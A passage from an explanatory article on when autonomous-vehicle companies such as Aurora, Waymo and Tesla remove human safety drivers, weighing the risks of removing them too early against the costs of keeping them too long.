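Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, put a person back for a different reason, a request from Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in late April 2025, and within about three weeks it had moved an observer into the driver's seat.

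Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that Paccar had asked for the observer because its truck contained prototype parts. There had been no crash. Aurora said that the truck did not need the observer to drive safely, and that the ADS would remain responsible for the whole driving task, including stopping if something went wrong.

By that description, the observer is not a safety driver, because nobody expects this person to take over. Outsiders would find this hard to verify. An observer in the driver's seat can reach the controls and might well use them in an emergency. Miles driven with an observer are slightly weaker evidence than miles in an empty truck, unless the company reports that the observer never intervened. Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles by the autumn of 2025 and reported no safety incidents attributable to its system. At the rate in RAND's calculation, human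 drivers would have had about 0.2 reported crashes over that distance.

In response, Aurora planned to introduce its second-generation hardware in the second quarter of 2026 and to switch to trucks from another manufacturer, International, which would run without an observer. In California, where it has had a permit only since August 2026, it has to start with a safety driver. A company can therefore be at different stages with different trucks and in different states.

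Paccar's request also shows that a vehicle manufacturer, like a regulator, can keep a person aboard from outside the software developer's company. The manufacturer has its own reputation and legal liability to consider, and less reason than the developer to hurry. It also knows things about its brakes and steering that the developer may not.

### Too early or too late

Removing the safety driver too early exposes people to failures that the driver could have caught. Keeping the driver longer than necessary costs money and may eventually add little safety, because once the software rarely fails, needless takeovers may cause about as many crashes as the driver prevents.

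Developers often add that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days, which works out to about one per 4.6 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would prevent about one such crash a year, and a fleet operating at Waymo's present scale would prevent about 45. Holding back a large fleet for a year would therefore be a serious loss.

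That argument has two weak points. Like Templeton's version, it assumes that the new system will be safe. Also, a robotaxi with a safety driver can still carry passengers, so the benefit is lost only if the cost of the drivers keeps the fleet small. The harm from delay deserves real weight near the end of a programme, when there is good evidence of safety, but early on it is mostly a reason to test faster.

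A company can also start by removing drivers from only a few cars on a few streets. If a system were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in every respect without the company knowing, it would cause about 0.1 deaths on average in a million driverless miles. It would also have about 38 injury crashes, based on Waymo's benchmark rate, so the company would discover the problem long before reaching a million miles. A cap on mileage therefore protects well against a system that is bad in general, but less well against one that drives smoothly until a rare event exposes a fault, as happened at Cruise.

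Gradual removal works only if the company is willing to reverse it. Tesla began by taking its monitors out of a few cars in Austin, and Nuro has started in four cities, but these steps offer little protection unless someone has decided beforehand which results would require putting a person back in the car. Waymo's Safety Board can restrict or suspend a service, and California can order drivers back into the cars. Elsewhere the decision may rest with the company, which saves money by removing its safety drivers, while most of the people who would be hurt if it removed them too soon are outside the car.
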